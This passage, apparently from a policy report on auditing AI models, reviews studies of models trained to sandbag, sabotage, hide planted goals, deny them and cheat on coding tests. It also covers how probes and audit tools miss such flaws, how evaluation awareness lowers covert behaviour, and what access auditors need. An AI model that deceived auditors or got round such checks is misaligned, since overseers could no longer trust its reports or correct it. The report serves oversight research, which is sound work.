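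The auditors, called the blue team, received the models' weights and test results but no information about the training. They could compare each model with a small model they knew to be benign, but not with the other suspects, because a real auditor may have only one model to examine. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model. Their evidence for each accusation also needed a legibility rating of at least 4 out of 7 from a referee.

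The blue team lost, classifying only one of the five models correctly in the first phase, which allowed 160 person-hours for reading transcripts, varying prompts and running deception probes. Cedar was sandbagging, but the team was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. The blue team was also 95% sure that a model called Yew was sandbagging, but Yew was a copy of the small benign model they had for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing.

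The probes pointed to Cedar, and relying on them would have given somewhat better answers. But they also reacted to a harmless overuse of double negatives that the red team had trained into two of the models, and the blue team didn't trust the probes.

In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Cedar's scores jumped after training on a single correct answer, and the team ended up classifying two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues later confirmed that this kind of training restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved benign models too, so an auditor could use it to remove sandbagging and still not know which models had been sandbagging.

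The researchers say they can't estimate how often such an audit would succeed, because they had only ten models, including five from an easier trial game, and one blue team. A regulator who wanted to certify auditors would need many more models.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours. One secretly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code designed only to pass the tests.

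The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model behaves this way. Because the models often revealed the behaviour when asked, the researchers then trained them not to. The milder method used example answers that reveal nothing, and the stronger one (KTO) also penalized answers that did reveal the behaviour. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

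The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most versions, use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, scaffolded | 53.2% |
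| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's internals. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. "Scaffolded" means a second AI model writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results, so the agent doesn't have to think of the prompts.

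White-box tools helped with some behaviours. One model was biased against AI regulation. In the version trained on documents with the milder hiding method, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting. It found the bias in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, whose labels mentioned AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But scaffolded prefilling did better, at 15 of 16. Orgad and colleagues want interpretability methods to beat standard baselines such as prompting, but these methods mostly failed to do so on this benchmark.

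Some failures came from the agent. For the model that cheats on programming problems, the autoencoder's labels mentioned competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and puzzles. Honesty steering did harm because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A more capable agent might get more out of the same tools.

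### What a certificate from one set of models is worth

The value of white-box tools also depended on how the researchers had trained the flaw into the model. The table compares the average success rate with five white-box tools to the rate with chat alone.

| Flaw planted with | Method of hiding it | Effect of adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | milder | less than 1 point |
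| Documents | stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | stronger | −3.8 points |

A regulator would conclude that internal access helps auditors if they were tested only on the first group, but that it hinders them if they were tested only on the last group.

The best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, has the same problem. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so its average on the two groups trained on conversations must have been about 31%. An auditor could therefore be certified for finding more than 80% of hidden flaws in models trained on documents, yet miss more than two-thirds of the same flaws in models trained on conversations.

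One possible explanation is that some training methods produce stronger behaviour, which is easier to notice. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

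The tools' scores still varied widely, and the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so randomness in training probably doesn't explain the variation.

The researchers also distilled 96 more models, training them on the outputs of models that already had a quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. Quirks were also usually hard to find when the researchers had worked them into a developer's ordinary training data. That is closer to how a real flaw would arise, so scores on typical planted-behaviour models probably overstate how well the tools would detect real flaws.

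The best results also generally required a copy of the model from before it acquired the quirk, which an auditor of a new commercial model may not have. The models had about 1 billion parameters and harmless quirks, and Szablewski and colleagues leave larger models and dangerous behaviour to future work.

A certificate should therefore state how the test models acquired their flaws, and a regulator should require a minimum score for each training method as well as a good average. The test set should also include benign models. All 56 AuditBench models have a hidden behaviour, and the scoring doesn't penalize the agent for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, so a high score is little evidence that the agent avoids false alarms. Because the models are public, auditors could also tune their tools to them, so a regulator would have to commission new models regularly and keep them secret.

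### Behaviour that nobody planted

A tool that finds planted flaws may be less useful on behaviour that arose by itself. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this with experiments on prompts. An AI investigator read a model's answers to real users, picked out something unexpected and edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function that returns random numbers. The call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11, but the model usually gave a smaller upper limit. The function's parameter names caused the mistake. The model made it in 26 of 30 answers when the parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

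The researchers turned each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the frequency by 50 points or more, and as false if it changed it by 15 or less. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It either saw only the conversation or could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder or an activation oracle.

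None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed AUROC by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points, depending on the tool and its settings, and every change was within the margin of error. The results were similar for a second model, and when OpenAI's and Google's models made the predictions.

Karvonen and colleagues think planted flaws are easier to detect because they put something into the activations that doesn't belong there. For example, if a model is hiding a secret word, a tool may show that word in a conversation that never mentions it. The cause of ordinary behaviour, however, is usually in the prompt already, so a tool can show that the model is representing "max" and "min" without showing that these names caused a mistake. The natural-language autoencoder's text explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the claims that were true.

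They also question whether coming up with hypotheses requires such tools. A natural-language autoencoder had helped trace Claude's Russian answers to English prompts back to badly translated training data. But two older Claude models, given only a description of the problem, named that cause among their first three guesses in 16 of 20 attempts.

This test included no circuit-analysis tools, and its predictor could read activations but not steer the model. The test also covered only causes that anyone can find by editing a prompt. Auditors most need internal tools for questions that no edit would settle, such as whether unspoken evaluation awareness changed an answer. Failing on the easier questions is still a bad sign, and an auditor who has passed a test on planted flaws shouldn't assume that the same tools can explain everyday behaviour.

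### How accurate deception probes are

Probes seem well suited to a performance test because they produce a score that a regulator can compare with a threshold. The evidence on deception probes is mixed, even when researchers train and use them on the same model and so avoid the drop in performance that comes with moving a probe to another model.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) built probes for Gemma 2 9B by giving it the same factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive. With the usual instructions, the average AUROC on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers was 68.9%. The best all-round probe they could select reached 72.1%. Picking the best probe for each set after seeing the results raised the average to 79.7%, but an auditor who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect can't choose that way.

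They also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer only 2.7%. On one set, in which the model contradicts facts it has learned, probes trained with the usual wording scored 37.4%, worse than guessing, while those trained with a wording about lying under pressure scored 69.7%. Yet probes trained on examples from the same set they were tested on scored at least 99.3% on nine of the ten sets. The activations contain the information needed to detect the lies, but a probe trained on one kind of lie often misses another.

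In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much better generalization. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 types, and the probes read six layers rather than one. To check an agent at work, they added a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". For agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task, the best probe scored 98.7%, and the best monitor that read only the agent's actions scored 97.7%.

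They then tested the probe on eight models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. The probe had to distinguish a model's denial of its real goal from its denial of a goal it didn't have, so it couldn't rely on the wording of the denial. Its AUROC ranged from 90.4% to 99.7% on five models, and was 81% and 83% on two others and 63% on one trained to underperform at maths. However, the probe's median of 90.8% was no better than the 91.3% from a much simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it was truthful.

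The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Natarajan and colleagues used simple probes, each trained on about 200 statements, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more data and found that performance was still improving when they ran out of it. A general lie detector therefore looks more feasible than it did. But these probes are designed to detect statements the model believes are false, not true statements that mislead. Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that false positives may be a problem in real use. In one of their two test environments, long tasks caused false positives unless the added question was quite specific.

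### When real problems are rare

A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. On one hidden-goal model, a probe from *Telling FIBS* caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest ones. Suppose an auditor runs it on 10,000 denials, of which one in a thousand is a lie. There are 10 lies, and the probe catches about 9. There are 9,990 honest denials, and it flags about 200 of them. Of roughly 209 alarms, only 4.5% are real. In general,

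share of alarms that are real = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

where r is the share of lies caught, f the false-positive rate and p the share of denials that are lies. In a test set where half the denials are lies, the same probe would be right in 98% of its alarms. AUROC gives no warning of this difference, because it doesn't depend on how common lies are.

If one in a thousand denials is a lie, the probe's false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09% for half its alarms to be real. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a regulator would have to test the probe on more than 3,000 honest denials without a single false alarm.

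False alarms become a bigger problem when an auditor asks one model many questions and fails it after any alarm. If each question has a 2% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, an honest model has a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of passing 100 questions, so the auditor would fail about 87% of honest models.

A second test of everything the probe flags would help a lot. If it were equally accurate and made independent errors, 69% of the denials that failed both tests would be lies. But errors often aren't independent. A model that overuses double negatives could set off two deception probes for the same harmless reason, so the second test should use a different method, such as steering the model or training it on correct answers.

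### Why a clean result doesn't prove absence

An auditor who finds nothing has learned something, and the amount depends on how often the tool misses a flaw:

odds of a flaw afterwards = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false-positive rate)

If an audit tool has a miss rate of 6% and a false-positive rate of 2%, a clean result divides the odds of a lie by about 16, so a one-in-1,000 chance becomes about one in 16,000.

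This holds only if the 6% miss rate applies to the case being tested, and the rate can vary even within one model. The model here steers customers towards a fictional cloud company when its instructions identify the user as a business customer. For free users, its training keeps it close to the original model. When it denied the goal to free users, the probe flagged 2% of the denials, the same as its false-positive rate. The miss rate was therefore 98%, so the formula multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.98 and the clean result provides no evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal when serving free users. An auditor who tested only that setting would clear a model that deceives business customers.

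Small tests also leave the miss rate very uncertain. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign ones. A researcher working with an automated agent identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone missed two of the three saboteurs because its summary left out damning evidence from individual transcripts.

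This audit examined behaviour rather than activations, but the same statistics apply to any method. An audit that misses 63% of saboteurs would catch three out of three about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on three models can't rule out a miss rate that high. A perfect score on 56 models would rule out miss rates above about 5%, and ruling out rates above 1% would take 299 models. These figures assume that the test models are independent samples of the flaws that matter. AuditBench's 56 models share 14 behaviours and one base model, so they amount to fewer than 56 independent samples.

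Nobody knows how closely planted flaws resemble real ones, and testing more models of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem. The saboteurs in Anthropic's test did not try to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues list concealed sabotage and evaluation awareness as untested. The rules of the sandbagging game barred the red team from training models to defeat white-box detectors, although Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such training can succeed. A dangerous mechanism might also stay inactive on every prompt the auditor tries, in which case a tool that reads activations would have nothing to detect.

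The most useful evidence about audit tools would probably come from planting flaws in copies of the model under audit, since detection rates on one base model may not hold for another. The people planting the flaws should use several methods, including distillation and ordinary training data, and should make some copies conceal the flaw or evade the auditor's tools. They should also include benign copies with odd habits, without telling the auditor which copies are flawed. The auditor should also test the tools on natural behaviour whose cause is known from prompt experiments, and run the audit under different system prompts and types of user.

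An auditor with this evidence could report how often the tools found each type of flaw in this model, under which conditions, and with how many false alarms. A regulator could compare such reports across developers even if every auditor used different tools. But the auditor couldn't certify that the model has no dangerous mechanism, because the detection rates apply only to flaws that somebody thought to plant.

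## What it costs to build and maintain tools for each model

An audit like this needs tools built for, or at least tested on, every model it covers. Someone has to record activations, train the tools, describe the latents, label examples for probes, check the results, and repeat some of this work when the model changes. For a probe, the main expense is usually labeling. For a full set of sparse autoencoders, the main expenses are computation and, less obviously, checking the latent descriptions.

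### Autoencoders for every layer

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public account of what it takes to build a full set of autoencoders. The Google DeepMind team trained them on every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and on a few layers of a 27-billion-parameter one. For the two smaller models, they covered three places in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders and 30 million latents. The number of autoencoders rises to over 2,000 if it includes versions that differ in how many latents are active at once. The project used over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

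It also filled a lot of disks. An activation in the 9-billion-parameter model has 3,584 numbers of four bytes each, and many of the autoencoders trained on 8 billion tokens. For one place in one layer, that comes to

8,000,000,000 × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 terabytes

The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once by running the model again. They would have had less reason to store activations if they had known the best training settings in advance, so a standard that fixed those settings could remove much of this expense.

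Building a single autoencoder takes a modest amount of compute. One with 131,000 latents processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours. The total grows because researchers want an autoencoder for every layer, place and setting.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as its predecessor, and that over 1 trillion parameters were trained. It includes tools that help with circuit analysis by following latents across several layers. These tools connect every pair of layers they cover, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples their size. The team trained the version that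 spans all layers only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. An auditor may not have the resources to do the same for a frontier model.

Alibaba's Qwen team released a comparable set of autoencoders in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). It covers only the residual stream, but in every layer of seven models, including two mixture-of-experts models. Multiplying the published layers and widths gives 544 autoencoders with about 37 million latents in total. In describing the training, the team gives no figure for computation or storage.

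Six of the seven models are base models, which have not had chat training. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents another set, which a different team trained for the chat versions of Qwen3 because those are closer to what people use. Auditors also mostly examine chat models, so they may still have work to do after a developer's free release.

### Describing latents and checking the descriptions

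People can't read examples for millions of latents, so language models write the descriptions. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each latent was active. They showed 40 short excerpts per latent to Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote a description. This costs $200 per million latents, or $0.0002 each. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports about the same price with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and about $0.003 per latent with the larger GPT-4o.

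Latents that are rarely active take more text to describe. In autoencoders with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With text closer to the autoencoders' training data, the share that was never active fell to 1%. An auditor would need far more than 10 million tokens to describe the latent for something that happens in one conversation in a million.

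Checking the descriptions can cost much more than writing them. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structure. For each latent, a language model answered about 40 questions to judge whether the latent had a clear meaning. Judging 141 latents cost $28.76, or $0.20 each, a thousand times the price of the cheapest description. Only about 17 of the 141 passed.

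Limiting the judge to latents that reappeared in separately trained autoencoders cut the bill to $2.94, but it then found about 9 clear latents instead of 17, and the extra autoencoders also cost money. Latents for proteins may also be harder to judge than latents for language. Paulo and colleagues propose several cheaper scores, one of which needs only a 400-million-parameter model, so $0.20 is probably towards the high end.

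### An estimate for one model and for six developers

The cost of processing every latent is

layers × latents per layer × price per latent × number of models

Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers, and each of its autoencoders has 81,920 latents, which makes 5.24 million latents in all. Suppose that six developers each release four models of this size a year, that each layer gets one autoencoder, on the residual stream, and that nobody reuses descriptions.

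| What happens to each latent | Price per latent | One model | 24 models a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap model describes it | $0.0002 | $1,000 | $25,000 |
| GPT-4o describes it | $0.003 | $16,000 | $380,000 |
| A judge tests it, at the Boltz-1 price | $0.20 | $1.05 million | $25 million |

If each autoencoder takes the 195 chip-hours calculated above, training adds about 12,500 chip-hours for one model and 300,000 for 24 models. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that is $25,000 per model and $600,000 a year. Storing the activations the way Google did would take about 10 petabytes per model. The estimate leaves out staff, failed runs and running the model itself, and there seems to be no public figure for any of these at a frontier developer.

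The largest commercial models could have more layers and need larger dictionaries. Covering three places in each layer would triple the cost, and training under several random seeds to find the stable latents would multiply the training cost again. But Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary would let 24 models use one set of descriptions, if the method works on models much larger than the 1-billion-parameter ones they trained it on. An auditor could also test the latents of just one layer for about $16,000.

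Writing descriptions costs almost nothing, so a regulator who asked only for a described dictionary would add little expense, but the descriptions may be inaccurate. Producing evidence that they are right is expensive.

### Natural-language autoencoders and probes

A natural-language autoencoder needs two language models instead of a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the main stage of training for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs. That is 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,700 at an assumed $3 per hour. They warn that the cost may be prohibitive at frontier scale, but they give no compute figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

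This cost covers training an NLA on only one layer, and the results depend on which layer is chosen. In a test on a model with a planted flaw, the output of an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the flaw's root cause, but the output of NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. An auditor who doesn't know which layer to use may have to train several NLAs.

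NLAs are also slow to use. They generate about 500 tokens of text per activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full, though these are common in real audits. They suggest that sparse autoencoders and probes, unlike NLAs, might scale to monitoring every token.

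More elaborate tools do not always find more. In the same test, AI agents found the root cause more often with an NLA, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any setup. The autoencoders had latents for individual symptoms, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

A linear probe for Qwen3.5-27B would have 5,120 weights, while the autoencoders for all 64 layers together have about 54 billion, twice as many as the model itself. Once someone has recorded the activations, an ordinary laptop can fit the probe.

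Labelling examples for probes can take many hours of human work. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) used up to 1,000 labelled examples for each probe, which would take a person about 17 hours at one minute per example. Rare behaviours take longer. At the rates in Bakker and Louizos's tests (1.0% to 4.8%), collecting 500 unsafe answers would mean checking between 10,000 and 50,000 answers, or 170 to 830 hours of work at the same speed. Specialists in biology or cybersecurity would charge far more per hour than ordinary annotators, but there seems to be no public price for labelling this kind of audit data, or for circuit analysis, which the analyst has to start again for each behaviour.

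### When the model changes

Developers keep changing their models after release, and each change could break a tool. Duan trained four kinds of probe on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, updated the models in 12 ways, and tested the old probes on the new versions.

Some updates quantized the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model's weights. A developer can keep the add-on separate or merge it into the model. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantized model. The table gives the share of test cases in which a probe got clearly worse or became unusable.

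| Update | AUROC fell by at least 5 points | AUROC ended below 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Whether a probe got worse also depended on what it detected. Across all the updates, probes for personal information got clearly worse in 57% of cases. Probes that distinguish unsafe requests from ones that only sound unsafe got clearly worse in 8%, even though some of the updates retrained the model's refusals.

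AUROC understates how much a probe degrades after a model update. The median probe for high-stakes situations lost only 1.4 points of AUROC, but its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. The second figure is rough because the test sets had at most about 150 negative examples. Still, a standard that required only an AUROC check after an update could miss the loss.

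Repair was easy. Duan used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the new version's activations back to the old one's, much like the maps used to transfer probes between models. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all 111.

Duan used a lenient criterion, counting a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 70%. Typical results were much better. Probes for personal information returned to between 85.3% and 86.1%, compared with 85.5% before the update. One map per layer serves every probe on that layer, and nobody has to label anything. Duan gives no price, though most of the cost is presumably in running the prompts through both versions of the model. The auditor also needs internal access to both, so the developer has to keep the old version.

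Duan also trained a program to predict which probes would fail before anyone tested them. When only 30% of cases could be rechecked, using the program to choose them found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did. But on a model it hadn't seen before, the program was barely better than simple averages, so it would be less useful to an auditor starting with a new developer.

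These experiments cover two small models and light fine-tuning. If a developer trains a new base model, the auditor faces the harder problem of transferring tools between separately trained models. Kim and colleagues needed 10,000 matched text positions for each new model to do this.

Larger tools can also keep working after a model update, with some extra work. McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by starting from those for the base versions, which was faster than training from scratch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, although they didn't study this carefully.

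A standard could require different checks for different kinds of update. Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning and making cheap spot checks after quantization. Requiring auditors to rebuild every tool after each update would waste money, but letting a certificate stand until the next major release would leave some broken probes undetected.

### What AI agents have changed

By late 2026, AI agents can do much of the reading and testing that used to take up researchers' time. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent that describes a latent, writes texts that should and shouldn't activate it, runs them through the model, and revises the description if the results don't match it. One latent's original description was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting,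 but the agent found that the latent responded to informal French.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description beat the original for 64% to 83% of latents, depending on the language model behind the agent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers compared each original with up to four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time by chance. The agent also revised its descriptions using the same scores the researchers used to pick the best one.

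The agent can also search for latents on request, which may save more money. Given a request such as "find latents for Spanish", it compares activity on different groups of prompts and keeps only the latents that separate them. An auditor could then test a thousand relevant latents for $200, at the Boltz-1 price, instead of testing every latent for a million dollars. This works only if the auditor can write prompts that bring out the property, and in that case a probe might work as well.

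Agents do not make autoencoders cheaper to train, and someone still has to check the agents' work, as Anthropic's trial audit of saboteurs showed. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say that verifying descriptions remains expensive.

### Who could pay

There seems to be no public breakdown of what developers or auditors spend on these tools. Lieberum and colleagues say the high cost of training full sets of autoencoders limits research outside industry, which suggests that most independent auditors couldn't build them without help.

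The developer can build the tools most cheaply because it already has the model, the hardware and the training data. But whoever builds a tool influences what it can find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which agents used a sparse autoencoder to look for a planted goal. The agents succeeded when the autoencoder's training data included the documents used to plant the goal, and failed when it didn't. A developer could leave out such documents by accident or on purpose, and the autoencoder would still reconstruct ordinary text well. An auditor who accepts tools from a developer should therefore test them on planted flaws that the developer hasn't seen.

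If auditors build their own tools, they can choose the data and settings themselves. But each firm would repeat the same work and pass the cost on in its fees, and firms competing on price would be tempted to use the cheapest tools they could defend. Perhaps only large firms would survive, leaving developers and regulators few auditors to choose from.

A regulator with its own laboratory could run the same tests on every developer's models and keep the tests secret. The laboratory would need specialist staff, a lot of computing power and enough security to protect valuable models. Fees from developers could fund it without giving any one developer control over the results.

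Public infrastructure makes most sense for things that contain no company secrets, such as software, labelled texts, instructions for planting flaws in models, and tools for open models. Neuronpedia already hosts some of these tools. A dictionary for a closed model reveals something about that model, so its developer would probably refuse to publish it. Public test texts can end up in the next model's training data, so auditors would still need a private set.

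An expensive standard would burden smaller developers most, because the cost depends on the number of layers and latents, not on revenue. A company with billions in sales might be able to afford $1 million per model to test every latent, while a start-up might find it impossible. A regulator could require probes and planted-flaw tests from everyone, and full dictionaries only from the largest developers. Small companies that fine-tune Gemma or Qwen models could start from the free autoencoders.

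The best arrangement is probably for developers to build the expensive tools and for someone else to control the checking. Developers would pay for both, but they would fund the checking through a levy proportional to their revenue, so that none of them could choose a cheaper or friendlier examiner.

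## What access an auditor needs to look inside a model

An outside examiner can check a developer's tools only with access to the model's internals, which developers have rarely given. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found that outside audits of leading models had mostly relied on black-box access, which lets auditors only send inputs and see outputs. They called for white-box access, which also lets auditors read or change activations, gradients or weights. (A gradient measures how much a result would change if one internal number changed slightly.) Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

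### What each kind of access permits

| The auditor can | Tools this permits |
|---|---|
| Send prompts and read answers | Behavioural tests |
| Read the model's raw reasoning text | Checking whether the model wrote that it was being tested |
| See log-probabilities | Measuring rare answers, comparing how likely "Yes" and "No" are |
| Read activations | Probes, sparse autoencoders, natural-language autoencoders |
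| Change activations | Steering, most circuit analysis |
| Fine-tune the model | Exposing sandbagging, planting flaws in copies |
| Copy the weights | All of these, on the auditor's own computers |

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token. Suppose a model would answer "Yes" to a dangerous question once in 1,000 tries. An auditor who sees only answers needs about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing "Yes" at least once. An auditor who also sees log-probabilities can find the 0.1% probability of "Yes" in one try.

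An auditor who is allowed to read a model's activations can't always build the tools to interpret them. Training a probe takes perhaps a thousand labelled activations, but training a sparse autoencoder can take billions. To build a natural-language autoencoder, an auditor must also be able to train copies of the model. A standard therefore has to specify how much access an auditor gets, as well as what kind.

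The usual names for access levels are too loose for this purpose. Casper and colleagues list "inner neuron activations" as an example of grey-box access, the middle category, but their summary of techniques allows interpretability only at a higher level. Charnock and colleagues also list activations under grey-box access, then leave them out of the middle one of their three proposed levels:

- Access Level 1 includes prompts and answers, raw reasoning text, versions of the model without safety training, and at least 20 business days to work.
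- Access Level 2 adds log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its tokens, and fine-tuning on the auditor's own data.
- Access Level 3 adds full access to activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the auditor chooses, and the developer's full internal test reports.

Level 2 access is considered "clearly within reach" for leading companies, but a mechanistic audit needs Level 3. A rule that only required grey-box access might not allow an auditor to run a probe. A safer rule would name the operations the auditor must be able to perform, such as "record the residual stream at every layer for up to 100,000 texts".

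Auditors also need information that isn't in the model, including training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access. Without the training data, an outside auditor could not have traced Claude's Russian answers to their cause.

### Why evaluators want more

Casper and colleagues argue that asking a model a limited number of questions can reveal a flaw but can't show that the model has none. A developer who knows the questions can also correct those answers and leave the flaw in place. They think internal access could provide evidence that a flaw is absent. Their example is a model that might agree with users' politics to please them. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's views.

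This test is sound in principle but would rarely clear a model. When a user tells a capable model "I'm a conservative," the model will almost certainly represent that fact, whether or not it then flatters the user. If one probe fails to find the information, another might find it.

A more pressing reason for white-box access is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) argue that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well until its release. They conclude that evaluators should assume models always recognize tests and that this affects the results.

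In one experiment, researchers edited the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 writes out before it answers. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the share of cases in which the model acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in another set of cases, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor with black-box access couldn't have run this experiment, because it requires changing the model's reasoning partway through.

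A model may suspect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, without writing so in its reasoning. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 0.8% of cases, while probes and a tool that puts activations into words found unwritten awareness in 6.5%. In another Anthropic study, descriptions from natural-language autoencoders showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

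The exact percentages deserve some caution because, as Šekrst and Geld pointed out, such descriptions might only reflect that a prompt looks artificial. Anthropic's steering experiments are better evidence. Suppressing the internal representations of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview somewhat increased certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Outside evaluators can't repeat those experiments without permission to change activations.

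Apollo Research also expects a model's activations to be harder to disguise through training than its answers. That may be true of ordinary safety training, but not of training aimed at defeating white-box detectors. *AuditBench* also showed that more access does not guarantee better results.

Apollo and AVERI demand that evaluators get access to raw reasoning text, fine-tuning, activations and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. They also say that if a company steers its model to reduce evaluation awareness in its own tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Finally, they want outside evaluators to get whatever access internal ones had, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works equally well.

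On its own, the demand for equal access would be a poor common standard. Auditors would be entitled to activations at a company that studies its models closely, but only to the model's answers at a company that doesn't. This might also discourage companies from doing internal interpretability work. A fixed minimum for every developer, as in the first demand, avoids this problem.

### Why developers resist

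Developers worry about trade secrets, private data and theft of the model. Even log-probabilities can reveal design choices. For example, if a model scores 100,000 possible next tokens using an activation of 4,096 numbers, the lists of scores can vary in only about 4,096 independent ways. Someone who collects enough complete lists can work out the model's width, here 4,096.

Activations can reveal more. Suppose that one step in a model multiplies an activation x by a table of weights W:

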